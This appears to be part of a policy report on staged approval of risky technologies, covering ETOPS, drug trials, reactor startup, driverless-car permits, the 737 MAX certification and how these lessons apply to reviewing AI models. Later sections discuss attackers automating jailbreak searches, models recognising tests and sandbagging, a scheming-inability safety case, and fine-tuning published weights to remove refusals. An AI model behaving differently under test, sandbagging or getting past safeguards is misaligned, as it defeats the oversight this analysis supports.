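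The shutdown rate is a poor warning of such events, because a disaster that stopped both engines would add only two shutdowns to the count. ETOPS therefore has many other requirements. Airlines must avoid having one person do the same work on both engines, and must carry enough fuel to divert at low altitude after losing cabin pressure. The aircraft needs three independent sources of electrical power.

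The record since 1985 is good. The FAA once thought 0.02 was the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits design improvements and aggressive maintenance to keep fleets within the ETOPS limits. Airlines also had a financial motive. At one industry seminar, their representatives put the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000.

DeSantis judges that by 2013 no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the rules were meant to address, though he acknowledges that some people may dispute this. In 2008 a British Airways 777 crashed just short of the runway at Heathrow after ice in its fuel system restricted the flow to both engines. He excludes this crash because landing is not part of the extended operation. That is reasonable, but the crash involved the kind of shared failure that is left out when the calculation treats engine failures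 as independent.

### How the Boeing 777 skipped the waiting period

The required service experience was a serious commercial problem for the Boeing 777, a large twin-engine aircraft designed for long routes. Airlines would normally have to wait two years for 180-minute approval, while competing aircraft with three or four engines could cross the Pacific on delivery. Boeing asked the FAA to grant the 777 this approval before its first passenger flight, an arrangement that became known as early ETOPS.

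The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) replaced service experience with five requirements, none of which the agency considered sufficient alone:

- Boeing had to design the engines and related systems to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had mainly required that an aircraft could survive one.
- It had to study the causes of shutdowns and diversions on its earlier aircraft and remove them from the new design.
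- It had to test those corrections and search for new faults. One engine of each type had to complete 3,000 simulated flight cycles, and one aircraft with each engine type had to make 1,000 flights that imitated airline service. A heavily used engine had to be on the aircraft for at least 500 of them.
- Failures during the flight tests had to be similar in type and frequency to those on twins that already had 180-minute approval.
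- Boeing had to track and correct significant problems during development and for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of airline service.

The FAA chose 3,000 cycles because 99 per cent of the problems that caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared by then. Boeing also had to keep one test engine ahead of the most heavily used engine in service, so that faults would appear on the ground first.

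Many pilots were unconvinced. Gary Wagner, an Air Canada pilot, asked whether people wanted to fly a new aircraft to its limits "when the paint is still wet". Richard Livingston, who chaired a passengers' association, argued that tests could not replace everyday service. Boeing replied that it could build 350 features for safe long-distance flight into the 777 from the start, whereas it had needed to modify its earlier twin-engine jets, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993).

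One critic objected that the required shutdown rate was too low for a test programme to demonstrate with confidence, and the FAA accepted this. By 1995 the 777 test aircraft had flown about 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours. An engine that just met the 0.02 limit would have an 89 per cent chance of running that long without a shutdown. An engine with five times that shutdown rate would still have a 55 per cent chance. The FAA therefore left the numerical rate out of the 777's conditions.

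Its case for early approval was that, in the FAA's experience, new equipment usually fell short because of basic mistakes in design or manufacture, which sufficiently thorough tests could find, and seldom because of random breakdowns. Aircraft with few problems during certification had also generally had few in service. This reasoning is plausible for a new engine that resembles older ones, but weaker for new technology, which may have faults that no one has anticipated.

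The agency also pointed to the Airbus A320. Four months after that aircraft entered service, its engines had a shutdown rate of 0.14, seven times the 180-minute limit, and the rate did not fall below 0.02 for another year. The early rate was high because the fleet had flown so few hours. There were only two shutdowns in the first two years, and the FAA concluded that the engines had been reliable from the beginning. The example shows that early rates can mislead, but two shutdowns are weak evidence about a different aircraft.

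European authorities were more cautious. Norris reported in Flight International in 1995 that they would allow no more than 120 minutes at entry into service, and wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable experience before allowing 180 minutes for the version with General Electric engines. Airbus also opposed early approval, although it had a commercial interest because its four-engine A340 did not need ETOPS approval.

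The FAA approved the first version, with Pratt & Whitney engines, about a week before passenger service began on 7 June 1995. By then, a test aircraft had made 1,000 flights in a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boeing Gets Critical Boost For Its Two-Engine 777 Jet*. Norris and Kingsley-Jones reported that the versions with other engines entered service without 180-minute approval. United Airlines, the first customer, chose to stay within 120 minutes for the first few months to reassure its pilots.

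The 777 still showed faults in service. By March 1996 United's pilots had made five unscheduled landings, for reasons including an unusual oil loss and a landing-gear door that would not close, according to The Seattle Times' *United Unhappy With 777* (1996). United had written to Boeing to complain, but a spokesman described the problems as glitches that delayed flights.

A harder test came in March 2003, when an engine bearing failed on a United 777 between New Zealand and California. The crew flew for 177 minutes on the other engine, against headwinds, and landed safely in Hawaii. The FAA made early ETOPS available to other new designs in 2007. Companies that use it must continue the special reporting of problems until the worldwide fleet has flown 250,000 engine-hours and, for twin-engine aircraft, the engine shutdown rate is within its limit and stable.

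A focus on engines can miss failures in other systems, as the Boeing 787 showed. Boeing designed the plane for ETOPS from the start, but regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two serious failures of its lithium-ion batteries, a technology new to airliners. DeSantis argues that regulators should apply ETOPS methods to any such new technology.

### Drug trials

Drug regulators limit exposure mainly by restricting how many people take a drug. Before a drug's first trial in the United States, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The company may start the trial after 30 days unless the agency stops it with a clinical hold.

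A phase 1 drug trial usually involves 20 to 80 people and is used to find side effects and a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in at most a few hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand, and provides most of the evidence for deciding whether the drug can be sold. If a drug fatally damaged the liver of one person in 50, it would kill about one person in a phase 1 trial of 50, but about 2,000 if 100,000 people took it before anyone noticed.

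Drugs have no common measure equivalent to the shutdown rate. Researchers choose a main outcome for each large trial, such as survival after five years, before they see the results. The company normally decides whether to proceed to the next phase, though the FDA can object. It needs the agency's explicit approval only to sell the drug.

A trial that measures deaths or disability can take many years. Since 1992, the FDA has offered accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases on the basis of a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can be used as a surrogate for longer survival. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if that trial fails.

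Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how slow withdrawing approval can be. The FDA approved it in 2011 because women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks, which the agency expected to mean healthier babies. In 2019 a larger trial meant to confirm the benefit showed neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies. The drug stayed on sale for about four more years, until the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. A law passed in 2022 lets the agency require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval and gives it a faster procedure for withdrawal.

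### Starting a reactor

A nuclear operator cannot limit exposure by starting with a few customers, because one severe accident can contaminate a whole region. Regulators instead control the order in which the hazard builds up. Fresh uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive, and the substances that make an accident so dangerous accumulate once the chain reaction is running.

Vogtle Unit 3, a reactor in Georgia, recently went through a version of this process. Before loading fuel, the owner had to complete nearly 400 sets of inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria the licence had set in advance. A criterion might specify the minimum flow that a safety system must deliver. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found in August 2022 that the plant met all the criteria. Operators loaded the fuel in October and started the chain reaction in March 2023.

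They then raised the power in stages. New reactors typically pause at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of full power, while engineers compare temperatures, coolant flow and the distribution of power in the core with their predictions. They also switch off equipment to check that the plant responds correctly. The operator goes to the next level if the results meet the criteria. NRC inspectors oversee the programme, but the operator does not need a new licence for each level. Unit 3 reached full power in May 2023 and entered commercial service at the end of July.

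The tests show whether the plant behaves as the safety calculations assume. Unlike a shutdown rate, they do not measure how often failures occur, and a few weeks at half power is too short to estimate the frequency of severe accidents, which designers expect less than once in many thousands of years of operation. Retreat is also only partial, because operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds but the fuel continues to produce heat and needs cooling long afterwards.

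### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three permits for automated vehicles. The first allows tests on public roads with a trained safety driver, the second allows tests with nobody at the wheel, and the third allows deployment, meaning use by the public. Each permit covers only stated conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. A taxi service also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues pilot permits for free rides and requires a further permit for paid ones.

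For years, the rules set no minimum mileage for moving from one stage to the next. The manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its vehicles under the intended conditions and considered them safe. In April 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. This minimum is similar to the 250,000 engine-hours in ETOPS, but it has no equivalent of the shutdown rate that ETOPS also requires. It ensures that a company has some experience but not that the testing went well, and 50,000 miles is far too few to measure the risk of a fatal crash.

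The permits do let the regulator reverse a step. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In October a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless tests. It judged the vehicles unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting information about their safety. Cruise kept its permit for tests with a safety driver.

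### What the four regimes share, and where they differ

All four regimes depend on measurable outcomes, such as engine shutdowns, patients' survival, coolant flow or crashes. While the evidence is incomplete, each limits exposure by restricting distance, number of patients, power level or driving conditions. Each step can also be reversed. The FAA can shorten a permitted diversion, the FDA can stop a trial, an operator can reduce a reactor's power, and the DMV can require a safety driver again.

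These schemes differ in who decides on the next step and in what can be undone. The FAA and California's agencies must grant each wider permission, while a drug company or reactor operator takes some of the steps itself under supervision. An airline can return to a shorter route the next day, but a patient who has taken a harmful drug may never recover.

The most important difference is how well evidence from one stage applies to the next. ETOPS is an unusually favourable case, because flying farther from an airport changes the consequences of an engine failure much more than its probability. An engine works much the same way three hours from an airport as half an hour from one, so short flights provide good evidence about its reliability over an ocean. But a drug may affect frail patients differently from the healthy volunteers in phase 1, and driving well in San Francisco doesn't show that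 a car can handle snow.

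## How much testing can show about rare failures

A company that wants permission for a driverless car or an AI model can often point to a long run of tests without a serious failure. How much such a record proves depends on its length, and for very rare failures, companies usually can't run enough tests.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with the same probability p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies:

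(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost equal to e^(−pn). Taking logarithms gives pn = 2.996, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about:

p = 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the product's failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, that bound is one failure in 100 trials. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials cannot show that. A single failure in n trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

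The rule also works for hours of operation. Airliner designers have to keep each catastrophic failure condition below about one occurrence per billion flight hours. To show that by testing, they would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for t hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of getting through the next thousand, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through the next billion.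 An observer who starts out more confident will end up more confident, but needs separate evidence to justify that initial confidence.

### Why software is especially hard

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

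The two NASA researchers then looked for shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to below 0.1 per cent as the first six bugs were fixed. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain take longer to find and each adds less to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system, where a twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold.

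Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using several versions helps, but no agreement on how much.

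Testing cannot show whether two versions of a highly reliable program fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for a century and probably never see it happen.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers might build software that reliable, but would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time.

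### The mileage problem for driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same kind of calculation for cars. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. They assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, and required 95 per cent confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Test miles needed | Time needed |
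|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the benchmark, given no deaths in testing | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20 per cent below the benchmark, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 years |

Less severe outcomes are much easier to test. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers on injuries.

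*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This makes little difference here, because the 275 million figure does not use the bell curve and the larger figures each assume nearly 100 deaths. A more substantial objection appears in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Its author argues that nobody builds such a car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had. This approach is more realistic, but developers still have to justify that earlier confidence.

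By Waymo's own figures, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the first row. They had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone. It also applies only to similar driving, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads.

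Waymo could collect a crash record for driverless cars only by first removing the drivers. The company says that it uses other methods to decide whether a version is safe enough before release, and treats the crash record as a check afterwards.

### What established industries use instead

Regulators approve airliners without three billion hours of testing because they also rely on backup systems, calculations about combined failures, controlled development and experience with similar designs, though some of these provide better evidence than others.

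With a backup, manufacturers can test how often each component fails instead of how often both fail together, which is too rare to test. In the earlier example of two hydraulic pumps, 300,000 hours without a failure, spread over many pumps, would show that each pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours. Multiplying the two rates to estimate how often both pumps fail assumes that the failures are independent, which is a judgement. That assumption is reasonable when engineers separate the pumps and their power supplies, but poor when the same program controls both.

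Engineers extend this arithmetic to the whole aircraft by working out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. The results are good evidence about parts that break but much weaker evidence about design mistakes, because engineers usually base the analysis on the design itself and may repeat its errors.

Treating controlled development as evidence of reliability is largely a convention. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a development method that has produced a sufficiently reliable product in each of n projects. An observer with no prior opinion of the method should put its chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8 per cent. Few developers could prove that their earlier products were reliable enough to count as successes. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the aviation software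 standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

Service history is the most direct evidence, because it comes from real use. If a fleet flies 90 million hours and a system never fails catastrophically, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 30 million hours. That limit is still about 33 times higher than one in a billion, and most of the evidence comes years after approval. Service history supports a new design only if it is similar to the old one, and engineers have no accepted way to measure similarity between programs.

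A safer approach is to rely less on the software. British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A developer can test a claim of that failure rate by running about 30,000 demands without a failure. The plant then needs separate safety equipment to reduce the remaining risk.

### What clean tests show about an AI model

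Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in three million conversations and finds no dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below one in a million. If the chatbot then handles a billion conversations a day, there could still be almost a thousand dangerous answers a day. Whether this is tolerable depends on the harm. A thousand pieces of bad cooking advice are a nuisance, but one usable plan for a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe.

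To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean conversations. A large company could run that many, since copies of a model can run in parallel and accumulate conversations much faster than aircraft accumulate flight hours. Checking the answers is harder, because, as Butler and Finelli noted, judging whether a program's output is correct can take much longer than producing it. If an automatic checker misses nine dangerous answers in ten, the bound from three million apparently clean conversations rises from 1,000 failures a day to 10,000.

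The rule also works only if the test conversations resemble a random sample of real ones. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 is in a language that the testers left out, and the model gives a dangerous answer in 1 per cent of those. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, ten times the supposed upper bound of one in a million. Testing more conversations in other languages would not reveal these failures.

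This condition does not hold when someone is trying to cause a failure. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker who automatically tries three million variations has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. Skilled attackers will need fewer attempts, because they concentrate on prompts that are likely to work. They can also reuse and share any prompt that succeeds, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations is a poor predictor of the rate they will achieve.

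The model may also break the condition. If it can distinguish a test from real use, it may behave well only in the test. It may also deliberately perform badly when tested on a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. More tests of the same kind would not reveal either problem.

### Safety cases

Because no single test result can support a claim of safety, some researchers and AI companies have turned to safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for advanced AI with four categories of argument, the first of which is that the model is totally unable to cause a catastrophe.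 *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to decide whether to deploy a system, and that regulators use them to check compliance.

The authors of a safety case divide a main claim into smaller ones and explain why the evidence supports each. They should also list defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn the argument. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in outline ran as follows:

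- **Claim:** When used inside the company, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.
- **Argument:** To do so, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and also to understand its own situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- **Evidence:** The model performed poorly in tests designed to measure them.

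Six outside reviewers examined this case in Barrett and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the case's unusually explicit reasoning but found serious gaps. The case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether internal use meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The second example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's claim concerned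 deliberate sabotage. Even so, if a mistake can pass ordinary checks and do this much damage, sabotage that looks like a mistake might too.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly at these particular tasks. The results only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use, they judged, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

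More broadly, Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write safety cases after building a model, and to argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case early, record each hazard and what they did about it, and update the case until they retire the system. Otherwise, the case may only justify a decision already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

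Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the safety case format is useful. He argues that it harms researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This only partly answers the objection, because a company that wants to release its model can favour convenient evidence at every stage.

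Outside review is a more direct remedy. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias towards confirming their own conclusions. But one round took them about four person-months, with little involvement from DeepMind. They left open whether reviewers could work fast enough for commercial release schedules.

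## When a changed product needs new permission

A certificate covers a particular design, but manufacturers keep changing their designs. Aviation law is meant to match the amount of new review to the size of the change. Repeating the whole review after every change would delay many harmless improvements, including some that make the product safer, but with no further review a manufacturer could get permission for one product and gradually turn it into another.

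### How aviation sorts changes

Under the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. The manufacturer can make such a change by a method acceptable to the FAA, without first sending in data. All other changes are major, and for these the manufacturer must show that the change and every area of the aircraft it affects meet the requirements. The FAA then amends the existing type certificate.

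The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate, rather than an amendment, when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that engineers would have to check compliance almost from the beginning. Moving an airliner's engines from the tail to the wings would usually require a new certificate.

Manufacturers prefer an amended certificate, partly because it lets them keep some older requirements. In principle, a major change must meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. But older rules can apply if the FAA does not consider the change "significant", to areas the change does not affect, or where newer rules would be impractical or add little safety. A change is always significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification,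 as pressurising a previously unpressurised cabin would.

Developing a derivative of an existing aircraft can cost much less than designing a new one. In 2011 an industry analyst estimated that fitting new engines to the Boeing 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Derivatives also have a safety advantage, because their unchanged parts have a service record that a new design lacks.

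A manufacturer could abuse this system by making a large change in small steps. The FAA (2000) revised the rule because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more designs with multiple changes. The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) tells applicants to add up related changes made since the requirements were last updated. If an aircraft's weight has already increased by 4 per cent and then 3 per cent, a further 5 per cent increase counts as about 12 per cent. Applicants must also look beyond the parts they alter. A new fuel tank may change how fuel moves through the whole system, so the old tanks need checking too.

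### How the process failed on the 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft, but in 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing jets for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead.

The larger engines made the aircraft's nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

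Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. On the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speed. A single activation of this version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with about 0.6 before. Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

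The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the safety documents, including the hazard assessment, were not consistently revised as MCAS changed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react immediately to an unwanted movement, but in a simulator in 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing never told the FAA about this, because no rule specifically required it to. In 2015 a Boeing engineer with authority to act for the FAA asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

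Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Employees therefore planned to present it as an addition to an existing system. That description was technically accurate, and Boeing did describe MCAS as new in some of the information it gave the FAA.

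Delegation made it less likely that the FAA would notice the problem. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had kept two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but delegated approval of one in December. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other and, at the same time, delegated approval of the final version. It certified the aircraft in March. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently, though it did not object to extensive delegation as such.

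### Two crashes and a grounding

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX leaving Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight, when an extra pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. That flight's captain did not mention this in the maintenance log.

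When the FAA finds a danger in aircraft already in service, it can issue an airworthiness directive that requires operators to inspect or modify every affected aircraft, or to fly it in a specified way. If the design has to change, the certificate holder must submit a correction for approval and make it available to all operators. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told 737 MAX crews what to do if the stabiliser moved on its own, but did not change MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let airlines fly the aircraft while Boeing rewrote the software.

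On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Three days later the FAA became the last aviation authority to ground the aircraft. A grounding order leaves the type certificate in place but forbids anyone to fly the aircraft. The FAA lifted the order after 20 months and issued a directive requiring corrected software that compares readings from both sensors.

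Official investigators broadly agree on these events but draw different conclusions about the rules. The international review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product process, but that the process dealt poorly with cumulative effects, interactions between systems, and human behaviour. Boeing and the FAA have maintained that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulations were flawed. They also accused the FAA of being captured by Boeing, a stronger charge than the international review made.

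Boeing's intentions and the pilots' actions are more disputed. The House report could not establish whether Boeing had deliberately deceived anyone. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. US accident investigators agreed with their Ethiopian counterparts that MCAS contributed to the second crash, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even if they were right, two crews in five months had not reacted as Boeing assumed pilots would.

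### Slow reform

Two provisions of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, address what went wrong with MCAS. One requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical controls without a pilot's command. The other restricts the delegation of work on critical features until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour.

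The Act also required the FAA to improve the rules for amended certificates and to consider limiting how long a certificate can be amended. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), from a group of six aviation authorities, rejected a time limit. The group proposed instead that regulators compare each new version with the design they originally certified. Otherwise, a series of modest changes could produce a very different aircraft without any of them requiring a new certificate.

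An advisory committee drawn largely from industry, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), said this approach could discourage improvements. It also opposed using a single number, such as thrust or weight, to decide when an aircraft needs a new certificate. Such measures had risen by up to 87 per cent for one Cessna jet, and by about 30 per cent for an Airbus family, without requiring a nearly complete review. The committee suggested requiring a new certificate for an airliner when at least three of five characteristics change enough: its configuration, airframe, systems, type of propulsion, and thrust or weight.

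This test would measure the overall size of a change better than thrust alone. But MCAS was a small piece of software, and its redesign would probably not have counted towards the three. It was dangerous because an assumption no longer held.

A 2024 law gave the FAA 18 months to propose a revised rule, according to CAEP (2024), a committee of the United Nations aviation agency. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the FAA was aiming for the end of 2025. In July 2026, the advisory Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee was still recommending definitions in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026), and the rule in force that August contained none of the proposed changes.

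### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices that use machine learning may want to retrain the software whenever they obtain more data, but they normally need the FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

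The FDA recommends that a plan for changing a product include a list of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. For example, the plan for a program that detects strokes in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new makes of scanner and release the updated version without new permission, provided that it still finds at least 95 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy ones. The plan could not add tumour detection, because that would be a new purpose.

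The law also limits gradual drift. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under a plan.

These plans avoid repeated reviews, but they depend on tests that cover the important risks. A manufacturer that tries many slightly inadequate versions on the same test scans may find one that passes by luck. The plans also suit only changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance.

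### Four changes to an AI model

Suppose Heron, the imaginary AI model from the earlier example, passed its review because it raised volunteers' scores by 2 percentage points, less than the limit of 5. Its developer now wants to change it.

A new safety filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests, is a good candidate for advance approval. The filter does not affect the volunteers' results, because they used Heron without safeguards. A plan could let the developer replace the filter whenever the new one blocks at least as many dangerous requests in a regularly refreshed test. If the developer updates the filter weekly, this would avoid 52 reviews a year. The developer could also fix known weaknesses without waiting for a regulator to review each correction.

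Further training on the same base model changes the weights, so the earlier results may no longer apply. A trigger that counted only the operations in the latest training run would probably miss such an update, because the extra training might use 1 per cent of the original 3 × 10^26. Treating every update as a major change would catch it, but monthly updates would then require 12 volunteer trials a year. A plan could instead require a cheap automated test for each narrow update, such as better translation, and a new trial only if the model's biological knowledge appeared to have improved.

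Each new version should be compared with the version that passed review. If three updates each added 1.2 points to the volunteers' scores, none would look alarming beside the previous version, but together they would raise Heron's effect from 2 points to 5.6, above the limit.

New tools can make Heron more capable without changing its weights. With a web browser and a program for running code, it could work as an agent, carrying out long tasks instead of only answering questions. A rule that defined the product by its weights would not cover this change. Aviation's test of whether the original assumptions still hold would detect it, if the reviewers had recorded which tools Heron had when they tested it. Of the four cases, this is most like MCAS, which became more dangerous when Boeing extended it to new flight conditions.

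Reviewing every combination of tools would be impractical, since customers can connect their own at any time. Reviewers could initially test Heron with a wide range of tools and require another review only for a new kind of tool, such as one that controls laboratory equipment. The initial review would take longer but would cover many later changes.

Modified copies are the hardest case. If the developer publishes Heron's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests. In aviation, an outside company that makes a major change to someone else's design needs its own approval, called a supplemental type certificate. A similar AI rule could cover companies that sell modified models, but a popular model may have thousands of variants, each needing at least a check. The rule would also do little about an anonymous user with a private copy.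 Before the weights are published, reviewers would therefore have to train more dangerous versions of Heron themselves and test them. This would avoid separate reviews of most copies, but a mistake in that review might be impossible to correct once the weights are public.

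## Which measure should trigger a review of an AI model

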